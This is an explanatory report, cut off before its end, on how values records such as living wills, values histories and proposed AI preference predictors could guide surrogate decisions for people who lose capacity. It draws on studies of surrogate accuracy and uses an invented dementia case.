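# Recording a person's values while competent to guide an AI proxy after decline

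## What a values record is for and who would use it

Dementia, stroke, delirium and severe mental illness can take away a person's ability to make decisions. Someone else then has to decide whether to treat an infection, who will pay the bills, where the person will live and whom they will see. A person who expects this can leave a record while still competent. The record can be anything that shows what they value or want, such as a signed form, a letter, an interview or, in recent proposals, an AI model trained on their own words. Relatives and doctors have long used written records to guide these decisions. Researchers now propose that an AI system could use them too, either to advise the people who decide or to make the decision itself.

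Patients often need someone else to make medical decisions for them. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked capacity when key medical decisions had to be made. On psychiatric wards, the average was 40% to 45%. The share is higher near death. According to the American Bar Foundation's *Researching Law* (2019), seven in ten Americans over sixty who need medical decisions in their final days cannot make them. Most of the research concerns medical treatment, much of it life support, although others also make many nonmedical decisions for people with dementia.

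### Capacity, surrogates and the standards they follow

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Capacity is specific to each decision, so the same person may be able to choose lunch but unable to choose between hospital and home. An advance directive is a document that gives instructions for care after loss of capacity, names someone to decide, or does both. Advance care planning is the wider process of thinking about, discussing and recording wishes for future care.

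A surrogate is a human who makes decisions for a person without capacity. The person may have named one in a directive. If not, American law typically requires the hospital to find one from a list of relatives and friends, as the University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* explains. Michigan and some other states have no such automatic rule, which is one reason the University of Michigan's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* urges adults to name a decision-maker in advance. In this report, an AI proxy is an AI system that uses the record to advise on, or make, decisions for a person without capacity.

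Two standards guide whoever decides for the person. Substituted judgment means deciding as the person would have decided if they still had capacity. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what the person would have chosen and a moral claim that this choice is the right one. Better prediction can help only with the factual question. The best interests standard means choosing whatever would benefit the person most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in the same circumstances.

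Funer and Hempeler set out the accepted order of precedence for surrogate decisions. A surrogate should first follow wishes the patient expressed, ideally in a directive or during advance care planning. If no expressed wish fits the situation, the surrogate should work out a presumed wish from the patient's values, earlier choices and remarks on related subjects. The surrogate should turn to the patient's best interests when nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, or when the patient never had capacity. A record may therefore contain an instruction that settles the matter, or it may supply the material from which someone else has to infer an answer.

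The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, give a reason other than accuracy for ranking the instruction above the inference. Signing a directive is an act of deciding, like giving consent, while old letters that suggest a preference are only evidence of it. On this view, a clear instruction would carry more authority than even a very accurate inference. The argument is strongest when the person understood the situation they were deciding about, but directives are often too vague for the decision at hand or do not apply to it.

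### Ruth, an invented case

Ruth is an invented person. At 71, healthy and with full capacity, she records what matters to her. At 80, she has moderate dementia and lives in her own home, where her daughter visits every day. She can say that she likes her kitchen and hates to be hurried, but two decisions now have to be made, and she cannot keep the risks and benefits of a serious choice in mind long enough to weigh them.

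Ruth develops pneumonia. Her doctor can send her to hospital for intravenous antibiotics and oxygen, which would give her a better chance of surviving but put her among strangers in a place she will not recognise. The doctor can also treat her at home with tablets and concentrate on her comfort. Her daughter has a few hours to choose between them.

Ruth's daughter has some weeks to make the other decision, which is whether to move Ruth into a care home. Ruth has left the gas on twice and has gone out at night without a coat. A care home would keep her safer and give her company, but she would lose the house, the kitchen and the routines she still manages by habit. The choice involves money as well as care.

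Medical knowledge alone settles neither decision. In *Personal End-of-Life Healthcare Preferences Among Bereaved Surrogates to People With Dementia*, Bloom and Siedlecki (2025) asked 992 people what they would want for themselves in a case of aspiration pneumonia, a lung infection that follows when food or fluid enters the airways. The sample included 108 bereaved surrogates of people with dementia, 187 bereaved surrogates of people without dementia, and 697 people who had never been surrogates. Both groups of surrogates chose the most aggressive treatment less often than the people who had never been surrogates. If people who have been surrogates tend to answer differently, Ruth's daughter cannot assume that all sensible people would make the same choice, so it matters what Ruth herself would have said.

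Ruth's record could be a set of treatment instructions, a questionnaire about her values, her life story, the transcript of an interview with an AI system, or a model trained on her writing. Each would give a proxy a different basis for making the same two decisions.

### How accurately relatives predict

The natural comparison for any AI proxy is the person who would otherwise decide, in this case the daughter. The standard figure for how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a systematic review of 16 studies. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 hypothetical scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time.

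Researchers described a situation in which the patient could no longer decide, such as months in a coma on a breathing machine after a major stroke, and asked the patient whether they would want particular treatments. They separately asked the surrogate to predict the patient's answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) explains that researchers settled for this method because the best test would compare the surrogate's decision with what the patient wants once incapacitated, which nobody has a way of finding out.

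Contrary to common practice, the review found that surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin who were not, and that surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who had not. Later work has not changed the 68% figure much. Spalding (2021), in a critical review of 25 studies, *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, found general agreement that surrogates match patients poorly. She qualified this heavily because the studies varied in quality and may not generalise, and she wanted researchers to study how surrogates reach their decisions as well as whether the answers match. For dementia in particular, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the reported figures between 64% and 75%. The full range was 33%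 to 100%, and the 100% came from a trial arm with eight pairs. They found no literature establishing whether 71% should count as high or low.

Whether talking beforehand helps is less settled than the 2006 review suggests. Clayton and colleagues list five studies in which some form of planning was linked to better prediction. In one of them, Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. In Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, surrogates gave fewer "don't know" answers when patients had discussed their preferences, but no kind of planning was linked to fewer wrong answers. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites a similar null result among couples. Sulmasy asked about detailed talks with the surrogate, while Moorman asked about discussions with anyone, which may explain part of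 the difference. It would be a mistake for Ruth's daughter to treat a general conversation years ago as proof that she knows the answer.

The percentage of agreement can also be high even when the surrogate knows nothing about the patient. If 70% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, a stranger who predicts refusal every time will be right 70% of the time. Some studies correct for this with a kappa coefficient, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, raise a related concern that a correct prediction may reflect the background relatives share rather than knowledge of the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships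 to choose for themselves, to choose for their partner and to predict the partner's choice. Participants expected their partners to decide much as they would themselves. The design also separates predicting from choosing, which an accuracy score combines, even though a surrogate may predict one answer and then choose another.

Dementia seems to widen that gap. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) summarises a survey experiment, published this October, in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness. They endorsed life-sustaining treatment in 39.8% of cases when the patient had had normal cognition and in 21.5% when the patient had dementia. Even when an advance directive asked for the treatment, dementia lowered support by 18.6 percentage points. *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment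 Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, an earlier paper by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, who include members of the same team, found that people tended to choose what they would want for themselves when the patient's wishes were unclear. The experiment's respondents were members of the public reading short vignettes that gave neither the severity of the dementia nor the chance of survival, so the size of the effect in real care decisions is unknown. The result is still a warning for Ruth, because it suggests that some people would override a record that asked for treatment.

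These figures all concern a narrow range of decisions. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved treatment needed to save or prolong life, which is close to the pneumonia decision but far from the care home one. The closest evidence on housing is a 2010 Hong Kong study, which Clayton and colleagues include. Caregivers in that study correctly predicted an older person's preference about residential care in 79.5% of cases when the person had no cognitive impairment and in 62.5% when they had some. Relatives also tend to underrate everyday concerns. In Miller's 2019 study of 228 pairs, surrogates underrated how much the person with dementia cared about who helped them, not being a burden and taking part in social activities. Recording these preferences would fill a gap that affects daily life for years, but a relative who already feels sure of the answer might not think to check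 the record.

No study of this kind can show whether a surrogate was right about a particular incapacitated person. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the patient cannot confirm the answer now and may die without regaining capacity. A patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness and may answer differently than they would have before it. It favours hypothetical scenarios as the best available way to compare human and machine predictions, supplemented where possible by studies of people who were close to losing capacity. An AI system that scored 70% on such scenarios would have matched relatives at predicting what competent people say about imagined illness, but its accuracy on Ruth's move would still be unknown.

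### Finding, predicting and acting

An AI proxy could do three quite different things with Ruth's record, and each can go wrong in its own way.

If asked about the pneumonia, the system could search the record for passages on hospitals, antibiotics and dying, and return them in her own words with their dates. Her daughter could check the record and catch a misquotation or a passage taken out of context. This modest job has some value because stated wishes often fail to reach the people who act on them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a multicentre study in which patients' expressed preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

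The system could predict what Ruth would choose. Suppose she wrote a good deal about independence and loneliness but nothing about care homes. The system would have to infer an answer, either from people who resemble her, as the Patient Preference Predictor (P3) would, or from her own data, as its personalised version (P4) would. Her daughter would have no passage to check that estimate against. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that when a person's data contain relevant evidence, people should examine it directly instead of relying on a prediction. Without such evidence, she argues, a personalised model will at best repeat what is generally true of similar people, in language that sounds like the patient.

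An AI proxy could also act for the person, giving or refusing consent without a human decision. This idea appeals most when the person has no relatives. The American Geriatrics Society's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024) uses the word "unrepresented" for people who lack both capacity and a recognised surrogate. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to give an "autonomy algorithm" authority over the decision in such cases. A conference talk announced on the bioethics blog Medical Futility (2026) is about "robot surrogates" that would both guide and make decisions for unrepresented and other incapacitated patients. Whether any law would recognise such a decision is a separate question.

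A system that predicts a patient's preferences can end up making decisions as well as informing them. Annette Rid and David Wendler, who proposed the P3, imagined three ways of using its output: as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, and as a strong default that yields only to compelling evidence that the prediction conflicts with the patient's values. Under a strong default, a surrogate would still be present, but the prediction would decide most cases. Surrogates seem to want something closer to an aid to discussion. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's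 best interests.

AI surrogates have not been used much so far. Belanger's Ars Technica article, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (2025), reported that no hospital had yet deployed one, according to experts conducting or following the research. A month earlier, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) had presented a first proof of concept built on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues, who proposed the P4, wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of it. AI is entering the care of seriously ill people in other ways. The National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), a webinar series held this October, lists software that identifies patients who might benefit from palliative care, tools that interact with patients directly, and AI built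 into the clinical encounter.

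## Treatment instructions written as rules

The simplest record Ruth could have left is a list of instructions about treatment. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* (Terman, Steinberg and Hinerman, 2022) gives the format that all such instructions share: "if I reach a certain condition, then I want a specific intervention." From this, a doctor learns when to act and what to do. A rule can also refuse treatment, as in "if I am in a permanent coma, do not put me on a ventilator." With a rule that covered Ruth's pneumonia, her daughter would not have to infer what Ruth wanted.

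### From the living will to the grid

*Literature Review on Advance Directives* (Wilkinson, Wenger and Shugarman, 2007) traces the living will, the earliest form of advance directive, to the 1960s, when patients' rights groups and hospice advocates wanted to free dying people from futile treatment. California gave living wills legal force in 1976, and other states followed. A short living will covers one or two conditions and a few treatments. In Harvard Health's *Generic living will*, one condition is being "close to death". The person initials whether they would then want tube feeding, refuse it, or leave the decision to their doctor, and does the same for other life support. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Living Will* has "do" and "do not" boxes for dialysis, surgery, antibiotics and other treatments, and warns that the signer may receive any treatment they leave blank.

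In 1989 Linda and Ezekiel Emanuel published a much more detailed document, the Medical Directive. It is a grid that crosses illness scenarios with treatments, and the person makes a choice in every box. *Advance directives for medical care* (1991) reports that 405 outpatients and 102 members of the public in Boston took a median of 14 minutes to fill it in. The outpatients refused treatment in 57% of their answers for a coma with some chance of recovery, 79% for dementia, 85% for a persistent vegetative state and 87% for dementia with a terminal illness. Their answers differed little between treatments, even very different ones.

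The Boston patients seem to have based their choices more on the condition they would be in than on the treatment offered. If so, one overall goal for each condition would capture most of their preferences. Barak Gaster, Eric Larson and Randall Curtis took this approach in 2017 with a dementia directive that sets a goal of care for each stage of the disease. A worksheet in Governors State University's *medical situations and treatment* (2018) works similarly for illness in general. The person assigns each medical situation one of four plans, ranging from every possible effort to comfort care only. One plan leaves the person's agent to weigh benefits and burdens at the time.

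Compassion & Choices' *My End-of-Life Decisions*, a planning guide from an American advocacy group, divides dementia more finely. Its dementia form has 14 markers, such as "I can no longer feed myself" and no longer recognising loved ones while still seeming happy. For each marker the person circles one of four goals:

- living as long as possible
- no lifesaving treatments
- comfort, without any treatment that is preventing death from another disease
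- comfort, with all treatment stopped and food and water withheld

### Applying a rule

A proxy who finds a rule has to recognise the condition, match it to the treatment and then act. Under guidance from the American Medical Association (2022), the doctor first assesses whether the patient has capacity now and finds out whether the directive still reflects the patient's values, before checking whether the patient's circumstances meet the directive's thresholds.

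Those thresholds are often vague. Compassion & Choices has a separate form for ten life-sustaining treatments, all of which depend on a single trigger that includes the words "the prognosis is grave". One of the three conditions in Portugal's official directive is that doctors expect no recovery. Under a Nevada law, people can record what they want if they "get very sick and are not likely to get well". Terman and colleagues quote the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who asked how anyone would establish that a patient had reached such a condition. The Harvard form requires two doctors to confirm the patient's condition but leaves them to work out what "close to death" means.

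More precise wording would still depend on a prognosis, and doctors often cannot give one. Patients with heart failure, for example, often die suddenly from an infection or a disturbed heart rhythm. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) cites a finding that the median patient with heart failure still had a 50% chance of living another six months on the day before death. It also cites Joan Teno and colleagues, who found that doctors and families did not treat a directive as applicable until the patient looked "absolutely, hopelessly ill". By then life-sustaining treatment had failed, and the doctors would probably have stopped it even without a directive.

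Markers such as being unable to feed oneself avoid much of this difficulty because a carer can observe them, but several can be true at once. A woman who no longer recognises her daughter may also be unable to dress herself. If she circled different goals for those two markers, her proxy has two conflicting instructions, and the form does not rank them.

Matching a treatment to a written rule fails when the patient's illness differs slightly from the one in the rule. In *Respecting End-of-Life Treatment Preferences*, Crane, Wittink and Doukas (2005) describe a woman with advanced cancer who had told her doctor that she did not want resuscitation if her heart stopped. In hospital she developed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which threatened her life without stopping her heart. The hospital doctor felt obliged to put her on a ventilator and give her drugs to support her blood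 pressure. She was too ill to object, and her notes contained too little about her values for anyone to tell whether she would have wanted the ventilator.

Even when a rule fits the patient's situation, doctors and institutions may not follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which all the doctors would withhold resuscitation given a specific directive, a named proxy and an earlier discussion with the patient, but only 82% would withhold artificial feeding and 80% antibiotics. Margaret Bentley, a nurse in British Columbia who had looked after people dying of dementia, wrote her own directive in 1991, when the province had no law on the subject. She refused food and fluids but did not specify food by mouth. Years later, when she had advanced dementia, her husband and daughter asked her nursing home to stop feeding her. The administrators refused, a judge presumed that she had meant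 only tube feeding, and staff went on feeding her for five years. Terman and colleagues, who support directives like hers, blame several flaws in the drafting. The clearest is the missing word "oral", which she could easily have added if anyone had warned her.

### Counting the boxes

Adding boxes to cover missing rules quickly makes a form longer. The Medical Directive has four scenarios and about a dozen treatments, which makes nearly 50 boxes. Combining Compassion & Choices' 14 dementia markers and 10 treatments in one grid would make 140, but each box would still cover both a curable infection and a fatal one. Dividing each box according to whether the new illness is probably curable, uncertain or probably fatal brings the total to 420, and separating treatment at home from treatment in hospital brings it to 840. At the speed of the Boston patients, filling in the form would take four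 hours or more. Every further yes-or-no distinction would double the time, and there could still have been no box that fit the woman with the pulmonary embolism.

People may not use the detail that a grid offers. The Portuguese directive asks about 12 items under each of three conditions, which makes 36 boxes to fill. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022), palliative care patients and their caregivers filled it in, and each participant's 12 answers were the same under all three conditions. This could be a considered view, since all three conditions are grave, or people may have chosen their answers once and copied them across.

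Setting a goal for each stage keeps the form short, but then someone has to translate the goal into treatment. "No lifesaving treatments" clearly rules out a ventilator. It is less clear whether it rules out antibiotics, because the same drug may save a patient's life in pneumonia and relieve pain in a bladder infection. Fagerlin and Schneider compare writing a living will to drafting a statute. Legislators have to decide on a rule, imagine every circumstance in which it might apply, and find words that cover those circumstances and no others. They never fully succeed, so courts have to interpret statutes. Wills that distribute property work better, partly because most people have little to leave and few likely heirs. Lawyers have also spent centuries settling what the standard phrases in those wills mean, while no such profession exists to interpret living wills.

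### The case against living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider concluded that the United States should stop promoting living wills. For the policy to work, people would need to have living wills, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The document would then have to reach whoever is deciding, and that person would have to understand and follow it. They argued that none of these conditions was being met or was likely to be.

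Only about 18% of Americans had a living will at the time. In one study of dialysis patients, all thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had one. People who did sign were often guessing about treatments they barely understood. Choices also depended on how a treatment was described. In a study of 201 older people, 12% chose a treatment when researchers described it negatively, 18% when they used the language of an existing directive and 30% when they described it positively. More than three-quarters changed their minds at least once when only the description changed. Preferences also shift over time, which would leave some signed documents out of date.

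Completed living wills were often missing from hospital charts. Researchers checked the charts of 182 patients who had completed a living will before admission; 26% of the charts recorded it accurately and 16% contained the form. In another study, a quarter of patients received care inconsistent with their living wills.

Fagerlin and Schneider recommended replacing living wills with the durable power of attorney, a document that names someone to decide for the patient. It is cheap and simple, and the person named will know the facts when a decision is needed. They made an exception for patients whose medical situation is plain, whose crisis is imminent and whose preferences are specific and strong. The doctors Sudore and Fried later drew a milder conclusion from similar doubts. They argued that planning should prepare patients and surrogates to make good decisions when the time comes, instead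 of asking patients to decide in advance with incomplete information.

*Enough* is persuasive as an argument about public policy, but weaker as advice to one person who has already decided to leave a record, because it no longer matters how few people sign living wills. The problem of missing documents also looks easier to solve now than it did in 2004. Fagerlin and Schneider thought it the easiest of the five problems to fix, though at too high a cost, and an AI proxy that already held Ruth's directive could produce it in seconds. But faster retrieval would not fix the earlier problems. If Ruth misunderstood what a ventilator does when she ticked the box, the directive the AI proxy produced would still contain her mistake. Naming a surrogate does not guarantee accuracy either.

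### Whether a directive helps surrogates predict

A directive might be useful evidence of what the patient wants even when none of its rules fits exactly. Ditto and colleagues tested this in *Advance directives as acts of communication* (2001), a randomised trial with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates, mostly spouses or children. The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine scenarios, which included the patient's current health, emphysema, Alzheimer's disease, terminal cancer, stroke and coma.

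The trial had five arms. In the control arm, surrogates made their predictions without a directive. In the other four, they first read a directive the patient had completed. Two of these arms used a directive based on illness scenarios, and two used one based on values. In one arm of each type, the patient and surrogate also discussed the directive.

None of the four interventions significantly improved accuracy for any scenario or treatment. Surrogates were right about 70% of the time whether or not they had seen a directive. In pairs where the patient had no earlier directive, discussion made surrogates more comfortable, more confident and seemingly better informed, but no more accurate. In a much smaller trial by Martins and colleagues, with 58 pairs, a doctor led the discussion. Agreement improved on eight of the 12 items, compared with three in the control group, but the difference was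 not statistically significant.

Most of the surrogates in Ditto's trial had known the patient for decades, and they may have trusted their own impression over a form. Directives seem to help strangers more. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a related study in which directives did not help patients' own primary care doctors predict their wishes but did help emergency doctors who had never met them. An AI proxy that has only Ruth's record is more like the emergency doctors, so a directive might help it even if it would add nothing for her daughter. This extrapolates from doctors to software, and none of these studies tested it.

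### What rules do well

Ditto's trial measured how well surrogates predicted patients' wishes, but a written refusal has authority as the patient's decision. Ruth's daughter can also check its wording on the signed page, and anyone who disagrees with her can at least argue about the same sentence.

Written instructions also carry legal weight that remembered conversations may lack. A car accident in 1983 left Nancy Cruzan in a persistent vegetative state, and her parents asked to stop her tube feeding. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that a state could require "clear and convincing evidence" that she herself wanted this. Compassion & Choices warns that in a growing number of states the law presumes consent to tube feeding unless the person has refused it in writing. By 2007 all but three states had laws authorising written treatment instructions, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Some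 countries make validity depend on registration. *Portuguese Advance Directives* explains that in Portugal a government health employee must enter the directive in a national register, and *Consent for withholding life-sustaining treatment in cancer patients* describes a South Korean system in which a directive has legal force only once it is in the national database. Registration is a burden on the person, but it lets hospitals look for directives in one place.

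Rules work best for refusals that hold in nearly all circumstances. Someone who rejects blood transfusions on religious grounds does not need to predict a prognosis or describe a stage of illness, because the answer is the same in every case. People can also write more exact rules once they know which disease they have. In *SpezPat*, a randomised pilot study too small to settle the matter, doctors' treatment decisions were more likely to match lung cancer patients' wishes when the patients had a directive written for that disease instead of a general one.

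### Ruth's rules

Suppose that at 71 Ruth completed Compassion & Choices' list of ten treatments. The first item is antibiotics for a life-threatening infection, and the possible answers are yes, no and a trial period. Her daughter must first decide whether Ruth's prognosis is "grave", which would trigger the instructions. This is unclear because Ruth's mental decline is irreversible but her pneumonia may be curable. Even if the prognosis is grave, Ruth's answer does not help her daughter choose between the doctor's two plans. Both involve antibiotics, so "yes" or "trial period" would allow either plan and "no" would forbid both.

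A directive based on stages could do much better. If Ruth had written "in moderate dementia, treat me where I live and do not send me to hospital", her daughter would have a clear instruction to choose the tablets, and the doctor would know what Ruth had asked for. Her daughter would still need a doctor to confirm the stage, and she might wonder whether Ruth had pictured an illness this treatable. How far her daughter may depart from the instruction is a separate question.

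The same forms give almost no guidance on moving to a care home. One of the 14 dementia markers is "The only option to care for me is in a nursing home", but it is used to trigger a choice about medical treatment. Ruth could use it to refuse lifesaving treatment after moving, but it wouldn't help her daughter decide whether to move her. Compassion & Choices also notes that its directives do not cover financial matters, so selling the house to pay for care would need separate authority.

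Ruth could have written her own rule, such as "if I am no longer safe at home, move me". Her daughter would then have to decide what counts as safe. An automatic shut-off valve might solve the problem with the gas, but it would not stop Ruth going out at night. "Never put me in a care home" avoids that judgement and is easy to check, but it would bind her daughter even if her daughter fell ill and could no longer visit every day.

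## Values histories and inventories of everyday preferences

A treatment rule usually states a choice without the reason for it. When the illness falls outside the rule, as it did for the woman with the pulmonary embolism, doctors have no stated reason to guide them. People can supplement an advance directive with a values history, a structured questionnaire about what matters to them and why. Inventories of everyday preferences cover parts of daily life that treatment forms leave out, such as when to get up and what to wear.

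### Two forms with one name

Two American teams used the name "Values History" for quite different forms in the late 1980s. David Doukas and Laurence McCullough developed the earlier form in 1987. Lambert, Gibson and Nathanson acknowledge this in a note to *The Values History* (1990), their article about the later form.

In *The Values History* (1991), Doukas and McCullough describe a form that a patient completes with a doctor after signing a living will. They expected this to take up to five visits or a year. The patient first chooses between length of life and quality of life, which should help the doctor judge whether to offer a treatment that prolongs life but reduces comfort. The patient then chooses the values that matter most to them in terminal care, to show what they mean by "quality". In *Predicting the Health-Related Values and Preferences of Geriatric Patients* (1994), Mold,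 Looney and colleagues used a version that listed 14 values, including thinking clearly, not being an unnecessary burden on the family, feeling safe and secure, making one's own decisions, being with loved ones at death and having one's religious beliefs respected.

The second half of the form contains directives. The patient accepts or refuses resuscitation, a respirator, a breathing tube, intravenous feeding, intravenous fluids and drugs, medication by other routes, tube feeding and dialysis. For all of these except resuscitation, the patient can also ask for a trial that either stops on a date the patient sets or continues for as long as the doctor sees a medical benefit. The patient can also accept an ordinary hospital ward but refuse intensive care, name a decision-maker, and name anyone who must be kept out of the decision.

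Patients explain their choice beside each directive in terms of the values they picked earlier. Doukas and McCullough wanted doctors to use these explanations to find inconsistencies while the patient could still discuss them. The explanations could also help a proxy later. If a patient refused a respirator because she did not want to die among machines, her proxy could reasonably ask whether she also meant to refuse a few days on one after an operation.

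The second form, the Values History Form, grew out of a New Mexico programme that Gibson describes in *Reflecting on Values*. In 1987–88 the programme trained volunteers as temporary guardians for hospital patients with no family or identified decision-maker. Most of these patients came from care homes or had been homeless, and were very unlikely ever to have given clear medical instructions, so the volunteers drew up questions about other things that concerned the patients. They soon realised that people should answer such questions for themselves while they still could, and the University of New Mexico's Institute of Public Law developed the list into the form.

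Gibson argues that the form records the reasons behind a person's medical conclusions, while ordinary directives record the conclusions themselves. The original form begins with any legal documents the person has signed and any wishes they have expressed about particular procedures. Its main part consists mostly of open questions under ten headings. The form does not explain how to use each answer, but the likely uses are fairly clear.

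| Heading | Examples of what the person answers | What a proxy could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Health | How they feel about their health; how well they manage meals, sleep and washing | The starting point for judging a decline |
| Doctors and carers | Whether they trust their doctors; whether a doctor should make the final decision | How much weight to give medical advice |
| Independence and control | How important self-sufficiency is; how failing abilities would affect that | Whether needing help would itself distress them |
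| Relationships | What part family and friends play; what unfinished business worries them | Whom to involve, and where to expect conflict |
| Attitude to life | What they enjoy, fear, laugh at and cry about | What a good day contains |
| Illness and dying | Where they would prefer to die; how they feel about life-sustaining measures in coma, terminal illness or irreversible chronic illness | The general direction of treatment |
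| Religion | How their beliefs affect their attitude to serious illness | Religious reasons for or against a treatment |
| Living environment | Whether they have lived alone; how hard it is to keep their surroundings comfortable | What sort of home would suit them |
| Finances | Whether they worry about paying for care; whether they would spend less on it to leave more to relatives | How to weigh the cost of care against an inheritance |
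| Funeral | What they want, and what they have already arranged | What to do after the death |

Gibson says that other directives ignore who the person is now, "the only information that is real and not hypothetical". Answers to the questions about hobbies and fears fit that description. The answer to the question about how the person would feel about independence if their abilities declined fits it less well, because a healthy person has to guess.

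A later version, the University of New Mexico School of Law's *Values History Form*, puts attitudes to life first and legal documents last, and drops the list of procedures. It also replaces several yes-or-no questions with open ones. Instead of answering "Are you happy to be alive?", the person now explains what makes life worth living, which gives a proxy much more information. The section on money is worse than before. It replaces a question about spending less on care to leave more to relatives with space for general comments about finances. The old question was one of the few that made people choose between two things they might both want.

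### From a value to a choice

Suppose a man writes that independence matters most to him, and then has a severe stroke that leaves him unable to swallow. His son and daughter could both cite that statement to support opposite decisions about a feeding tube. His son wants the tube because a few weeks of support might give his father time to recover and go home. His daughter would refuse it because she expects him to survive but need help with everything.

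They disagree about the prognosis, and perhaps about what their father meant by independence. He might have meant dressing and cooking for himself, or making his own decisions, which he could still do from a wheelchair. Even if they agreed on both points, they would need to know how much risk of lasting dependence he would accept for a given chance of recovery, which they can't learn from his written statement that independence matters most.

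A proxy could easily misread a patient's general preference for quality over length of life. Mold and colleagues reviewed the records of 178 patients without significant cognitive impairment, with an average age of 76, at a geriatric clinic in Oklahoma City. All had answered a modified version of Doukas and McCullough's form. Asked to choose between quality and length of life, 82% chose quality, yet 78% of all the patients wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped, and 76% would accept a respirator. Even if everyone who chose length of life wanted resuscitation, at least about 60% of the patients must have chosen quality and wanted resuscitation too. A proxy who took "quality over length" to mean "do not resuscitate" would therefore have been wrong about at least seven in ten of those who chose quality.

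These patients' answers may have been consistent. The clinic asked what they would want if their hearts stopped right then, in the doctor's office, and most of them were living fairly independently. They may have expected resuscitation to return them to a life they liked. They might have refused it in advanced dementia, but the clinic did not ask about that.

People may also be able to bear losing something they value highly. Nearly two-thirds of the patients put thinking clearly among their three most important values, but only 21% thought that being permanently unable to make decisions would be worse than death.

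Heyland and colleagues tested the link between values and choices more directly in *Discordance between patients' stated values and treatment preferences for end-of-life care*. They interviewed 278 seriously ill or very old patients and 225 family members in 12 Canadian hospitals. Each participant rated the importance of several values from 1 to 10, then said how aggressively they would want doctors to treat the patient. Family members gave their own views rather than predicting the patient's.

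Most of the ratings did little to distinguish people who wanted resuscitation from people who wanted only comfort care. Being comfortable and suffering as little as possible averaged 10 out of 10 in every treatment group. Ratings for living as long as possible and for preserving life did differ between the groups, but they were only weakly associated with treatment preferences. The researchers measured the association with Kendall's tau-b, which they explain as C − (1 − C). For a value linked to longer life, C is the probability that, of two people, the one who rates the value higher also prefers more aggressive care. A tau-b of 0 means that C is 50%, the same as chance. The tau-b values were consistently below 0.3, which on this definition puts C below 65%.

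The researchers had predicted 18 correlations between pairs of values, but only seven appeared in the patients' answers. For example, they expected people who cared more about living as long as possible to care less about comfort, but the two ratings had a very slight positive correlation (0.14).

Heyland and colleagues take this as a sign that some patients do not recognise the trade-offs. They may be right, especially since many of those who had already decided about life support lacked knowledge of their illness and options. But it is reasonable to want both a long life and a comfortable one, and a person who rates each value separately never has to choose between them. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the rating scale. The study also compared ratings across people, so it does not show how much a proxy would learn from one person's written explanation of what comfort means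 to them.

*Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool*, which introduces a planning guide called LEAD, cites earlier research in which values did predict preferences for care. The guide therefore includes both. Earlier studies by the same team suggest why the prediction has limits. When healthy older adults imagined dying of pancreatic cancer, heart failure or Alzheimer's disease, the value they voiced most often in all three cases was reluctance to burden others, but their preferences about life-sustaining treatment and where to die differed between the diseases. A proxy would need to know both that the person wanted to avoid burdening their family and how they thought each disease would do so.

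Doctors still seem fairly willing to act on general statements. In *Advance directives. Effect of type of directive on physicians' therapeutic decisions*, 84% of doctors would withhold resuscitation when the directive named particular therapies, and 73% would when it made only a general statement. A general directive is firmer than a rating of comfort or dignity, so the doctors may have been justified. But a proxy with only a values form should be slower to infer a refusal, because many of Mold's patients wanted both quality of life and resuscitation.

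Better questions could close part of the gap. Heyland and colleagues recommend tools that make people rank a treatment's consequences or rate how much each one matters to them. Someone like Ruth will almost always answer "very" to "How important is independence?" It would be more useful to ask whether she would give up living alone to avoid a serious fall, and what would change her mind. An AI proxy would have the same trouble as a human reader in predicting her choices from importance ratings alone.

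### Everyday preferences

Preferences about daily life need much less interpretation than values meant to guide medical treatment. If someone says that getting up late is important to her, a carer can let her sleep without needing a prognosis. If her preference has changed, she can usually show it the next morning.

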